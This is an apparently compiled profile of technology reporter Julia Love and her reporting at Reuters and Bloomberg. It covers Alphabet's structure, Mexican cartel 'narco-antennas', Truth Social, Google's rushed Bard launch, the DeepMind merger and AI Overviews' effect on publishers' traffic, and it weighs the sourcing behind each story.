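# Julia Love: A Reporter's Coverage of Google and Alphabet at Reuters and Bloomberg

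## Early career and Reuters: Apple, Google, Mexico and labor, to June 2022

Julia Love is a technology reporter for Bloomberg News and its magazine, Bloomberg Businessweek. Since July 2022 she has covered Google and its parent company, Alphabet, which now largely means covering artificial intelligence. Before that she spent about seven years at Reuters, with a fellowship year at Columbia University in between. At Reuters she wrote about Apple and Google from San Francisco, then about business and migration from Mexico City, and finally about labor.

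People who invest in Google buy shares in Alphabet, a holding company, which exists mainly to own other companies. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, announced Alphabet in 2015. Google is a wholly owned subsidiary (Alphabet, 2017) and runs the search engine and advertising business that earn nearly all the money. Google formed its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory, with Google Brain, a research group in California.

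A beat is the company or subject that a reporter covers continuously. A wire service, such as Reuters, sells its reports to newspapers and websites, which often shorten them, change the headline or leave out the byline, the line that names the reporter. The same Reuters story can therefore appear in several versions, only some with Love's name. A co-byline credits one article to two or more reporters. Fortune, for instance, credits a Bloomberg story on the DeepMind merger to Davey Alba and Love. Readers can't tell from a co-byline which reporter found out what.

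### From teaching to the Apple beat

Love graduated from Duke University. Her first job in Silicon Valley was teaching a bilingual first-grade class in San Jose, according to a memo in which Sarah Frier, head of Bloomberg's Big Tech team, introduced Love to her new colleagues (Roush, 2022, *Bloomberg hires two reporters for Big Tech team*). Frier wrote that Love then worked for several publications, including the Chronicle of Higher Education and the San Jose Mercury News. Columbia Journalism School's *Columbia Announces 2020-2021 Knight-Bagehot Fellows in Economics and Business Journalism* (2020) also lists American Lawyer Media among her earlier employers.

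Love joined Reuters in 2015 as an Apple correspondent. Roush (2015) published the agency's announcement in *Reuters hires three tech reporters for San Fran bureau* on April 13, and Adweek reported that she would start in May. Reuters initially assigned Google, along with Facebook and Twitter, to Yasmeen Abutaleb, whose appointment it announced at the same time.

Love covered Apple and then Google at Reuters, and later biographies credit her with both. Reuters wrote in a later memo, which Talking Biz News published, that Stephen Nellis had taken over Apple "last November" from Love, "who moved to the Google beat". That must have been November 2016, since Love was still reporting on Apple's car plans in May 2016 and was writing about Alphabet by June 2017.

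### Apple's AI, Apple's car and Google's "Other Bets"

One of her early Apple stories, *Apple ups hiring, but faces obstacles to making phones smarter* (Love, 2015), reported that Apple was trying to hire at least 86 more specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data instead of following fixed rules. Apple wanted to catch up with Google in phone features that anticipate what a user needs, such as a reminder to leave early because of traffic.

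Privacy was the obstacle, because such predictions improve as a company pools the habits of more users, and Apple largely confined its analysis to the data on each person's own iPhone. A former employee told Love that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, kept user information for up to six months, while Apple Maps kept some for as little as 15 minutes. Outside experts doubted that Apple could match Google under these limits, although one academic thought they might attract researchers who like a new kind of problem. Apple's spokeswoman pointed to earlier remarks by Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, about adding intelligence without compromising privacy.

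The figure of 86 came from an analysis of job postings, so it measured Apple's planned hiring rather than its existing staff. Apple did not disclose the size of its machine-learning staff. The estimate that this staff had tripled or quadrupled within a few years came from a single former employee, who asked Love not to publish their name.

She again combined public information with unnamed sources the following spring. Love and Sage (2016), in *Apple explores charging stations for electric vehicles*, reported that Apple was talking to charging companies about their technology, according to one person with knowledge of the matter. They also found LinkedIn profiles of at least four charging specialists whom Apple had hired. They noted that neither the profiles nor the sources specifically showed that Apple was building charging stations. Apple, which had never publicly acknowledged a car project,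 declined to comment.

In her main Google story from these years, *Google Alphabet's challenge* (2017), Love examined whether the Alphabet structure was working, drawing on interviews with two dozen former Alphabet executives and employees. Alphabet had separated Google from 11 riskier ventures it called "Other Bets", including the thermostat maker Nest, the longevity company Calico and the research lab X. In 2016 the ventures lost $3.6 billion, while Google accounted for $89.5 billion of Alphabet's $90.3 billion in revenue.

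*How Alphabet Has Changed What It Means to Work for Google* (2017), a longer version that Fortune published with only Reuters credited, describes friction inside the company. Alphabet had given each venture a chief executive but kept control of strategy and financing, and some of those executives complained that they were really chief operating officers. Alphabet had also begun charging the ventures for shared services such as security and buildings, which ended what had amounted to a subsidy. Three people told Love that Alphabet had explored selling Nest in early 2016, under the code name Project Amalfi, two years after Google bought it for $3.2 billion. No deal followed. At Google itself, some employees felt that their job was now to pay for other people's inventions.

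An Alphabet spokeswoman repeatedly declined to comment. Former employees are not neutral sources, and alongside their complaints Love reported that Alphabet's share price was near its record, its life sciences venture Verily had raised $800 million from outside investors, and Waymo was among the leaders in self-driving cars. AI comes up only once in the story, in the description of a start-up that a former Google employee went on to run. In 2017 the open question about Alphabet was where it would find a second business alongside advertising, and the candidates were thermostats, cars and life extension.

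### Mexico City and the cartel antennas

Reuters then sent Love to Mexico City. Frier said that Love had begun to produce frequent exclusives and that the agency wanted her to dig into the effects of technology there. Her coverage went beyond technology. In *Julia Love*, her biography for the writing workshop Under the Volcano, she said she covered business and migration. Columbia Journalism School listed her subjects as the expansion of technology companies into Latin America, Chinese influence in the region, the business empire of the billionaire Carlos Slim, and US immigration policy.

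Frier singled out an investigation that Reuters published on July 15, 2020. *Drug cartel 'narco-antennas' make life dangerous for Mexico's cell tower repairmen* (Love, 2020) described how traffickers run a private radio network on the phone companies' towers. Cartels rely heavily on two-way radios because they reach a large group at once, are often encrypted, and do not easily reveal a user's position. The radios need antennas across the countryside. Cartels can put up their own masts, but the authorities spot those more easily and tear them down. Attaching a "parasite antenna" to an existing cell tower is cheaper and safer. The base station, which generates the radio waves, is left at the foot of the tower in a suitcase or picnic cooler.

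Love interviewed 14 current and former telecom workers. Twelve had seen such antennas, in several Mexican states between 2015 and 2020, on towers belonging to American Tower, AT&T, Telefónica, Axtel and Telesites, in which Slim's family is a major shareholder. Two technicians showed messages they had exchanged with colleagues about encounters with criminals, and one of them had a photograph of a device. Six law enforcement experts in Mexico and the United States explained the radio networks. Reuters withheld the workers' names and locations for their safety. Love's colleagues Drazen Jorgic and Tarmo Virki contributed reporting.

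The workers had a firm rule not to touch the cartels' antennas. One young technician learned it in 2018, when he cut the power to an American Tower site for routine maintenance and three armed men arrived within ten minutes. He told Love that he now connects any cartel equipment to a generator before he switches anything off. In 2016 five gunmen seized an engineer and drove him to their boss, who complained that his antennas kept failing. The engineer persuaded them to release him by offering to check the cartel's equipment if its men let him work on the tower.

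Five contract workers also described "security payments" for access to towers. Two people at an AT&T subcontractor put the usual price at 500 to 1,000 pesos a day, then about $22 to $45. An engineer on a project for Slim's phone company, América Móvil, recalled a single demand of about $1,000 in 2017. Reuters could not independently confirm any of these payments, but the engineer showed Love a contract under which Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker overseeing the work, paid an "allowance for site in dangerous city". Two other subcontractors told her this allowance had helped them cover extortion.

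Most of the companies replied that they knew of nothing:

| Company | Reply to Reuters |
|---|---|
| American Tower | No "credible reports" of parasite antennas or other cartel activity at its Mexican sites |
| Telefónica | No reports of parasite antennas over at least the past year |
| Axtel | No reports of incidents on the infrastructure it still owned after selling some towers in 2017 |
| AT&T | Does not tolerate or authorize payments outside those the law provides for |
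| América Móvil and Telesites | Declined to comment |
| Huawei | No reports of antennas; denied paying criminal groups or letting subcontractors do so; sometimes pays more where engineers are scarce |

These answers contradict the workers less than they seem to, because a company whose contractors keep quiet will have few reports to disclose. Industry executives and law enforcement experts told Love that many engineers are too afraid to report the antennas. Two other interviews are harder to reconcile with the answers. Gerardo Sánchez Henkel, a former compliance director at Mexico's telecom regulator, said he had regularly discussed the antennas with companies before he left government in late 2015. Marco Galván, who was a senior official at the trade group GSMA until early 2020, said all the operators frequently raised the problem of unauthorized devices.

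It is unclear how common the antennas were. Companies reported 62 to ANATEL, a Mexican trade association, between 2017 and mid-2018. One engineer estimated that they were on about 20% of the towers where his firm worked, and another recalled 30% at his own sites during a bad stretch in 2018. Under-reporting would explain some of the gap, but two engineers' estimates for their own areas are weak evidence about the whole country.

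Love presented her report on the cartels' abuse of the towers as the first in-depth account of how the practice worked and how it affected the workers. She noted that telecom companies and officials had acknowledged the practice for years, though Frier later wrote that Love had uncovered it.

### Columbia, labor and Truth Social

A week before that investigation appeared, Columbia named Love one of ten Knight-Bagehot fellows for 2020–2021. The fellowship pays full tuition for mid-career business journalists to take nine months of graduate courses, mainly at Columbia's business and journalism schools. In her year, it also paid a $60,000 stipend. Love studied internet governance and antitrust, the law against the abuse of market power.

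She then returned to San Francisco and spent her last year at Reuters covering labor, which she continued to do at Bloomberg in stories about migrants and undocumented workers. She also continued to break technology news, especially about Truth Social, the social network Donald Trump's media company built after Twitter, Facebook and YouTube banned him in January 2021.

In *Trump's Truth Social app set for release Monday in Apple App Store*, Love and Coster (2022) reported the launch date a day ahead. They cited a post in the app's test version in which the network's chief product officer told a user that release was set for February 21. Reuters (2022) had seen screenshots of the exchange. The app became available shortly before midnight Eastern time on February 20, according to Reuters' *Donald Trump's Truth Social app launches on Apple App Store* (2022), which Love and Helen Coster also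 reported. Some users could not register, and others were put on a waiting list.

In late June, Coster and Love explained that waiting list in the Reuters article *Politics trumps business in Truth Social’s war on Big Tech*. They interviewed 16 people who knew the company's operations, all of them anonymously, and read the filings of Digital World Acquisition Corp, the listed shell company that planned to merge with Trump's. They reported that the venture had shunned suppliers and staff it saw as liberal, while many engineers and technology firms wanted nothing to do with Trump. It had dropped Amazon's cloud service for political reasons and turned to two smaller providers, Rumble and RightForge. One person familiar with the technical work blamed the failed launch on those providers' servers. By June 1 users had downloaded the app 2.8 million times, and the company's target was 56 million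 users by 2024.

Digital World itself supported part of this account, having told regulators that several potential partners refused to work with the company because of its connection with Trump. The explanation for the server failure has less support, because it came from a single unnamed person and Rumble denied that its servers had technical problems at the launch. A representative of Trump's company complained that the reporters' questions contained "false and defamatory statements" but did not specify which were false and did not answer a follow-up.

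By then Love was leaving Reuters for Bloomberg. On June 13, 2022, Frier had announced that Love would join Bloomberg's Big Tech team on July 6 to cover Google. Frier told colleagues that antitrust and internet governance, which Love had studied at Columbia, were "highly relevant to her new role".

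## Google's response to ChatGPT, July 2022 to February 2025

Love's first months on Bloomberg's Google beat had little to do with AI. Fortune reprints some Bloomberg stories, and its page for Love lists three from the second half of 2022. In September, she and Davey Alba, who also covers Google, reported that Alphabet's health company, Verily, had raised $1 billion. In December, she wrote about the collapse of Kanye West's plan to buy the social network Parler and, with Gerry Smith, about YouTube's $14 billion deal to show National Football League games. AI appears in none of these headlines, but it appears in three of the four from 2024. Fortune chooses which stories to reprint, so this is only a rough measure of what she was writing.

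### The layoffs of January 2023

On January 20, 2023, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than 6% of its workforce, after similar announcements by Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies. Love, Alba and Mark Bergen reported the announcement, in which Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, took "full responsibility". Love and Alba then wrote about the mood among the staff, some of whom learned that something was wrong when they could not get into their corporate accounts. NDTV's *Julia Love And Davey Alba Bloomberg*, a page that collects the pair's joint work, dates that story to January 21.

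Love continued to cover the job cuts. Within days, she and Morwenna Coniam reported Pichai's argument that waiting would have made the problem "much worse". In February, she and Jo Constantz described middle managers as the main target of the industry's cuts. In April, she reported that Pichai had earned $226 million in 2022, more than 800 times the median for Alphabet's employees. A year after the first cuts, she and Alba covered the loss of hundreds more jobs in Google's hardware, voice assistant and engineering teams.

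AI had begun to influence Google's cuts before ChatGPT launched. Area 120, an in-house incubator Google set up in 2016, let selected employees work full time on their own small start-ups. In September 2022 Google cut it from 14 projects to seven, and 9to5Google reported that the group would focus on "AI-first" work. The January 2023 layoffs removed most of what remained. Bloomberg's *Google slashes most jobs at Area 120 incubator as part of cuts* (2023) reported that three projects would move into Google itself, and cited two people with knowledge of the matter who said that virtually everyone outside those projects had lost their job.

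### "Code red"

OpenAI, a start-up with close ties to Microsoft, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, software that learns from enormous amounts of text and generates its own. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the technique behind such models, but Google had no comparable product for consumers. Love later explained on a Bloomberg podcast, *Google’s Ambitious Moonshot Lab Comes Back to Earth* (2024), that search advertising pays for everything else at Google, so the company feared people would start asking ChatGPT instead of searching Google.

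In March 2023 Love and Alba described Google's response to ChatGPT in *Google’s Plan to Catch ChatGPT Is to Stuff AI Into Everything* (2023). Senior management had declared a "code red". Every product with more than a billion users had to incorporate generative AI (software that produces text, images or video) within months. Pichai was weighing in on details of product features, and Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, had submitted code changes to Bard, the company's chatbot.

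The reporters' sources compared this with Google+, the social network Google promoted from 2011 by requiring every key product to have a social component. Google once tied employees' bonuses to the network's success, and in 2018 it announced that it would close the consumer version. Current and former employees now expected some performance reviews to depend on adding AI to products. One employee said Google was "throwing spaghetti at the wall".

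Love and Alba also explained why Google had held back. Search results link to answers on other websites, while a chatbot gives a single answer that seems to come from the company itself. Mistakes and bias in a chatbot's answers would therefore do Google more harm. Some interviewees thought talk of Google's decline was exaggerated. Amin Ahmad, a former Google AI researcher, pointed out that the company had been putting AI into its core products years before its competitors, and an outside analysis found that Google dominated the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2020 to 2022. However, all but one of the researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left, some complaining that the company was large and slow.

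The report of the billion-user directive relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of it. A Google spokesperson rejected the comparison with Google+, saying that the company was mostly encouraging staff to try its AI tools internally and that only people on relevant projects were spending extra time on AI. But Google's own announcements support the reporters' account of how far the code red reached. By mid-March, the company had promised generative AI features for YouTube, Docs, Slides and its health-care products.

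### The investigation into Bard's launch

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. On April 19 Bloomberg published an investigation by Alba and Love into how the company had decided Bard was ready. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints the text. The reporters spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents, including screenshots of a discussion among employees Google had asked to test Bard before its release.

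One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". A third, who had asked it how to land a plane, wrote that it regularly gave advice that would end in a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause "serious injury or death". In February an employee had posted a message to an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

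Google employees whose job was to raise such objections told Alba and Love that the company had instructed them not to obstruct or try to kill the generative AI tools in development. In 2021 Google had promised to double the team that studied the ethics of AI. By 2023, workers said, the group was "disempowered and demoralized", and the January layoffs had included at least three members of the responsible AI team, among them its head of governance and programs. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and releases, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children.

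The central figure in the story is Jen Gennai, who founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply the company's AI principles, according to Google's profile of her, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In December 2022, soon after the code red, she called a meeting of the group and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Google scores its products on several measures of readiness. Gennai said child safety would still have to reach 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%. Alba and Love did not explain how Google calculates these scores, so it is hard to judge how much more bias a threshold of 85% would allow than one of 99%.

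In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it. Google released Bard shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment". Employees said the company's leaders expected the label to make the public more forgiving.

#### The replies from Google and Gennai

Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. Gennai said the decision had not been hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch that had stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

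Gennai defended the decision again after Google had renamed Bard to Gemini. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* paraphrases her as saying that it was sound because Bard was a preview product, and demos did not typically go through those review steps. An anonymous former high-level employee dismissed this in crude terms and alleged that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to leadership. Google answered that these were "old claims" from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products. By then, the company had dissolved her team into its compliance and trust and safety departments.

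Gennai and her critics agree that the reviewers identified serious risks, that she changed their analysis, and that Google launched Bard anyway. They disagree about what her changes did. The reviewers' original text would settle that, but neither Bloomberg nor Fox published it. The defense that Bard was only a preview is relevant to how much weight the review deserved, but it does not refute the reviewers' warning.

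Google also said in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*, a general account of its practices, that it had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early-stage AI projects. The workers' complaint could still be true, since a company can review more projects and still leave the final decision to its product executives.

#### How far the evidence goes

The internal messages are good evidence that Google had heard specific warnings before the launch, but not of how often Bard went wrong. Testers tend to write about the failures that alarm them, and nobody in the story gave an error rate or ran the same questions through ChatGPT. Some employees told the reporters that Google's checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Alba and Love reported no case of anyone being harmed by following Bard's advice.

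Eighteen interviews also can't establish what Google's workforce thought. Alphabet had well over 100,000 employees, and people who agree to talk to reporters about ethical lapses are more likely than their colleagues to believe that lapses occurred. Several who spoke on the record had left after disputes with the company. Margaret Mitchell, for example, had co-led its ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru until Google pushed them both out in the winter of 2020–2021.

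ChatGPT's role is less clear than the headline suggests. More than a dozen workers called the removal of Gebru and Mitchell, nearly two years before the code red, a significant turning point. One former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work". So Google's ethics staff were already in a weak position when ChatGPT appeared, and the code red seems to have made it worse. The strongest evidence for this is Gennai's December remarks about lower thresholds, because she was in charge of the reviews and Bloomberg's story contains no denial of the remarks.

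Alba later covered Bard without Julia Love. Fortune's *Davey Alba*, a list of her stories, includes one from July 2023 on the overworked and underpaid contractors who trained the chatbot, and one from October on Google insiders who doubted it was worth the effort.

### DeepMind, Google Brain and Google Cloud

The day after the Bard investigation, Google announced that it was merging its two main AI labs. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People inside Google tended to see DeepMind as a place for ideas that might never become Google products. The Brain team belonged to Google Research, the division that had developed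 the transformer.

Most of Alba and Love's report on the merger that created Google DeepMind came from Pichai's public blog post, including the appointment of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to run it. The reporters added that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research and was becoming chief scientist, would no longer manage large teams, according to two unnamed people. They also connected the merger with a change in Alphabet's accounts. From 2023 Alphabet counted DeepMind under corporate costs instead of the "Other Bets" that Love had examined at Reuters. Hassabis has since given up operational control of the laboratory and Dean is leaving Google, according to TechRepublic's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*.

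Love wrote about the merged laboratory again in September 2024, in a story with Alba and Curtis Heinzl about its work with Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and software to businesses. Executives told them that closer collaboration would bring research to market faster. Investors were pressing Alphabet to show that its spending on AI could produce new business. Jain appears to retell the same story in *Google's AI Innovation Bet*. In that version, Cloud employees now tell DeepMind's researchers how customers are faring with the laboratory's models, and Eli Collins, a vice president at DeepMind, describes a culture shift in which many leading laboratories have become "product-focused".

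The claim that this speeds up development comes from the people responsible for it, and neither account includes a measurement. The claim is more credible as a description of priorities, since executives were now presenting the push towards products as a success, and Google's ethics staff had complained about the same push 17 months earlier.

### Shared bylines

Love shares bylines most often with Alba, on six of the 15 stories on Fortune's page, while four carry Love's name alone. Other reporters join her when a story goes beyond Google or needs more people. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, shared the byline on a report that Apple was close to putting ChatGPT on the iPhone and was also in talks with Google. Jackie Davalos shared the byline on a story about both Alphabet's and Microsoft's results.

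| Date | Love's co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2023 | Davey Alba, Mark Bergen | Alphabet's 12,000 job cuts |
| May 5, 2023 | Rachel Metz, Davey Alba | A Google engineer's view that the company was falling behind in AI |
| April 18, 2024 | Davey Alba | Google's firing of 28 workers after a sit-in over an Israeli contract |
| April 26, 2024 | Jackie Davalos | Returns on AI spending at Alphabet and Microsoft |
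| May 11, 2024 | Mark Gurman | Apple's talks with OpenAI and Google |
| July 23, 2024 | Davey Alba | Alphabet's profits from data centers and advertising |

The dates are those of Fortune's reprints. Fortune also credits the Associated Press for the story on the sit-in.

### The X lab, smugglers and Musk's building sites

In May 2024 Love published a profile of X, Alphabet's laboratory for "moonshots", or very ambitious inventions. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s X Spins Off Moonshots in Favor of Financial Discipline* (2024) reproduces its opening, about Kathryn Zealand, an entrepreneur who had spent five years building an exoskeleton, a wearable machine that helps people move. Zealand wanted to help people like her grandmother, who had trouble walking. Love told the podcast that X at first loved the project, then nudged Zealand towards warehouse workers or video game controllers. Zealand left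 and turned the project into a start-up, Skip, taking a lower salary.

Love traced how X, Alphabet's moonshot lab, changed over more than a decade. Google founded the lab in 2010, and its first head, Sebastian Thrun, told her he gave projects as much money as they wanted. The creation of Alphabet in 2015 let investors see what the moonshots cost, and the lab came under pressure to show business plans. ChatGPT then drew Alphabet executives' attention back to search and AI. In January 2024 Bloomberg had reported dozens of layoffs at X and a new structure that would let projects leave with money from outside investors (9to5Google, *Alphabet restructuring X to allow for outside funding, results in layoffs*, 2024). Love's sources said the lab's budget had shrunk and it had become less willing to bet on expensive ideas. Some employees welcomed the freedom of leaving, while others felt X had given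 up on inventing the next Google.

X told Love that the change was an organic evolution of its mission, and its head, Teller, still describes it that way. In *Bringing Moonshots to Market*, Teller (2026) writes that by 2024 several projects were ready to sell but served industries that did not fit Google. An independent fund, Series X Capital, now invests only in projects from X. Over 18 months it backed three new companies, including Taara, a telecommunications project that Love had said could spin out soon. Love was right about the direction of the change, but its cause is less certain because Teller's explanation leaves out the tighter budget and Love's account of the budget relied on unnamed sources.

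Two other investigations drew on her earlier reporting about migrants and labor. In November 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek published her story on how smugglers use social media to recruit Americans to drive migrants. Its headline, according to Visura's *Social Media Migrant Smuggling*, was *Human Smugglers Exploit Social Media Oversharing to Recruit Coyotes* (people smugglers). According to Tech Griffin's summary, *Social media emerges as recruiting ground for human smugglers* (2023), smuggling networks post veiled advertisements on Snapchat and Facebook that offer thousands of dollars for a few hours' driving. They call the passengers "pollitos" (baby chickens) and look for teenagers without money, single mothers and the unemployed as drivers. When someone answers, the recruiter moves the conversation to an encrypted app.

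Law enforcement officials and defense lawyers described the practice to Bloomberg, and later work supports their accounts. The Texas Tribune's *Cartels turn to social media to lure Americans into human smuggling* (2024) found the same sequence, from a vague advertisement to instructions over WhatsApp, through interviews with eight defense attorneys, three prosecutors and four people police had arrested. In *22 Human Smugglers Using Social Media Charged in Law Enforcement Takedown*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona announced conspiracy charges against 22 alleged coordinators. The indictments describe recruitment through Snapchat and other social media.

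In February 2025 Love turned to undocumented labor at Elon Musk's sites in Texas, in an investigation based on interviews with ten workers. The workers can describe conditions at the sites where they worked, but their accounts cannot establish what share of the workforce was undocumented.

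## AI in Google Search and its effect on publishers, March to July 2025

In the spring of 2025, Love and Alba reported on websites that depend on Google for their readers. For about two decades, these sites had an unwritten bargain with the company. They let Google copy their pages into its index, the database behind its search results, and Google sent them visitors, who saw their ads or bought their products. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' trade association, described the arrangement in a court filing as indexing in exchange for referral traffic.

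AI Overviews, which Google introduced widely in May 2024, put a written answer above the links. AI Mode, which Google began testing in March 2025, turns the whole search into a conversation. Both rely on "grounding", in which Google's software retrieves web pages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Readers therefore have less reason to open the pages that Google still needs for its answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews and more than a billion of AI Mode.

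### The Businessweek cover story

Love and Alba's cover story for Bloomberg Businessweek, *Google Is Searching for an Answer to ChatGPT*, opens with a 2021 proposal by members of the search team for a chatbot that would greet visitors on the results page and answer their questions. Their managers refused because they doubted that the AI was accurate enough and because direct answers threatened the mix of links and ads that brought in more than $198 billion in 2024, almost 60% of Alphabet's sales.

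The reporters traced this caution back to 2012, when Google was preparing the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts for answering simple queries. A former employee said it was more than 95% accurate, but executives delayed it after it made a mistake in an internal presentation. After its release later that year, the argument shifted to Google's use of facts from other websites, a dispute that AI Overviews later revived on a much larger scale. Executives said internally that Google could use the information because it credited its sources in small print.

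In 2019 Google declared a "Code Yellow" because it might miss its quarterly target for search revenue, and it reassigned engineers to find out why people were searching less. Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that his team was "getting too involved with ads". Gomes soon moved to another job, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, took over search as well. Documents about the episode had already become public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

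After ChatGPT appeared, Google moved more than 1,000 engineers, about a fifth of search engineering, to generative AI, according to a former employee. Elizabeth Reid, who took over search in March 2024, then oversaw AI Overviews and tests of AI Mode, which resembles the 2021 proposal. On the Bloomberg podcast *Googling in the ChatGPT Era*, Love and Alba said former employees saw new energy in the search team, though its AI answers still contained many errors.

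The story is based on interviews with 21 current and former search executives and employees, most of them anonymous, and more than two dozen other people in technology and media. Google also let the reporters interview Reid and Pichai. This sourcing makes the story a strong account of how the company hesitated, but weaker evidence that search results have become worse. Some academics told the reporters that results had worsened, but this is hard to measure, and Google pointed to independent assessments that rated its results above those of other search engines.

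### The website owners' lost traffic

*Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025), The Star's reprint of an April Bloomberg story devoted to publishers, draws on interviews with 25 publishers and people who work with them. Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil, who ran the travel blog The Planet D, once got 90% of their traffic from Google. They lost half their traffic in the first months after AI Overviews launched and eventually lost 90%, and they stopped updating the site. Morgan McBride, who publishes home-improvement guides at Charleston Crafted, lost more than 70% of her visitors from Google at about the time she appeared in an advertisement for the company. Her display-ad income fell 65% over the following year.

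In October 2024 Google invited about 20 website owners to its headquarters. Mike Hardaker, who reviews outdoor gear, told Pandu Nayak, Google's chief search scientist, that most of the group had struggled for more than a year with little or no traffic. Hardaker's site had taken in $250,000 in 2023, but he was now using a food bank. Nayak apologized but would not promise that any site would recover. Bloomberg had detailed notes of the meeting and the recollections of people who attended. At least three of the sites have since closed.

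Google denied that AI Overviews had harmed websites' traffic and said it was misleading to generalize from individual examples. It also said the feature sent visitors to a more diverse mix of publishers, but gave no data. The analytics firm BrightEdge found that the sites receiving the most visits from AI Overviews were mainly large ones, such as Wikipedia, TripAdvisor and Google's own YouTube.

Google's objection to the examples was fair because, as with the interviews about Bard, people with a grievance had more reason to talk, so 25 interviews can't show how common such losses are. Some of the losses also began before AI Overviews launched widely in May 2024. McBride's traffic collapsed around April 2024, and Hardaker's group dated its troubles to 2023. Google was changing its ranking rules in the same period, partly to remove spam, and some owners thought those changes favored forums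 such as Reddit. The data firm Similarweb examined 67 small publishers at Bloomberg's request and found declines in all four subjects it covered, with the worst in travel. Similarweb said only that AI Overviews might have been a factor, and Google disputed that the sample represented search traffic as a whole.

Other evidence from 2025 was mixed. Similarweb figures in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) showed that traffic had fallen in a year by about 30% at CNN and around 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost. But three media executives told the trade publication Digiday that they had noticed no change after AI Overviews arrived, and Google's referrals to publishers had risen overall in 2024.

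Later measurements support the publishers more clearly. Search Engine Journal reports data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. It also describes a randomized experiment in which removing AI Overviews from some searches increased clicks on ordinary results by 38% and left users just as satisfied. Google had argued that AI Overviews mainly eliminate "bounce clicks", visits that people abandon at once. The experiment weakens that argument, because if it were right, users should have been less satisfied without the summaries. It doesn't disprove the argument, because users' satisfaction doesn't measure what each visit was worth to a publisher.

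The experiment is the best evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks, because it removed the summaries from searches at random. The 38% rise in clicks without them means that AI Overviews had been cutting clicks on those searches by about 28%. That is a serious loss for a small business, but an average effect of this size would not by itself explain why some sites lost 70 or 90% of their visitors.

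### The document on publishers' choices

On May 20 Alba and Love reported on an internal presentation that had surfaced in the search antitrust case. NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search* reprints their story. Chetna Bindra, a product management executive at Google Search, wrote the presentation in April 2024, a month before Google launched AI Overviews. One slide lists six ways to handle publishers' control over their content.

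The options differ in which use of a page they restrict: displaying its text in Google's results, using it for grounding, or training a model on it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) quotes the options, and Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options and How it Decided to Force Websites* also gives Google's label for each.

| Option | What publishers could do | Google's label |
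|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the existing controls, or leave Google's index | Likely unstable |
| 2 | Use the existing controls, with Google now saying that its "no snippet" setting also limits grounding | Likely unstable |
| 3 | Exclude sections of their content from indexing, training and display | For discussion |
| 4 | Stay out of features that answer questions directly, but keep their ordinary snippets and ranking | For discussion |
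| 5 | Stay out of the AI features, though Google would still train on their content | For discussion |
| 6 | Stop Google from using their content for grounding | Hard red line |

The presentation recommended the second option, and Google gave publishers no new controls. The "no snippet" setting keeps a page out of AI Overviews but also removes the short description under the page's ordinary link, which makes people less likely to click. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online creators, told the reporters that Google had known about a range of options and picked the one that protected itself most.

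According to The Verge's *Google rejected giving publishers more choice to opt out of AI search*, "silently update" referred to the information Google publishes about publisher controls, not to a secret change to the AI. Google would revise this guidance with "no public announcement". The suggested wording also avoided explaining the difference between training Gemini and training AI Overviews. Bindra summed up the approach as "Do what we say, say what we do, but carefully."

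Alba and Love described the "hard red line" as a rule that publishers who want to appear in search must also let Google's AI features use their content. On the slide, the label applies only to the option of letting publishers refuse the use of their content for grounding. The difference mattered little in 2025 because Google had adopted none of the four new controls.

A Google spokesperson called the document an early list of options that "doesn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions", and said publishers had always controlled how their content reached Google. A list of options doesn't prove a decision, but Google's conduct matched the recommendation. Publishers could refuse AI Overviews only by giving up snippets or leaving search, so they had little control.

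Reid testified on May 6 that if publishers could choose among AI features, each feature would need its own model, which would require many more chips and much more engineering work. This is a reasonable objection to the Justice Department's proposal, which would have let publishers refuse training for individual models and products. It is less convincing against the sixth option, because grounding happens when someone asks a question, and Google can leave a page out at that point without building another model.

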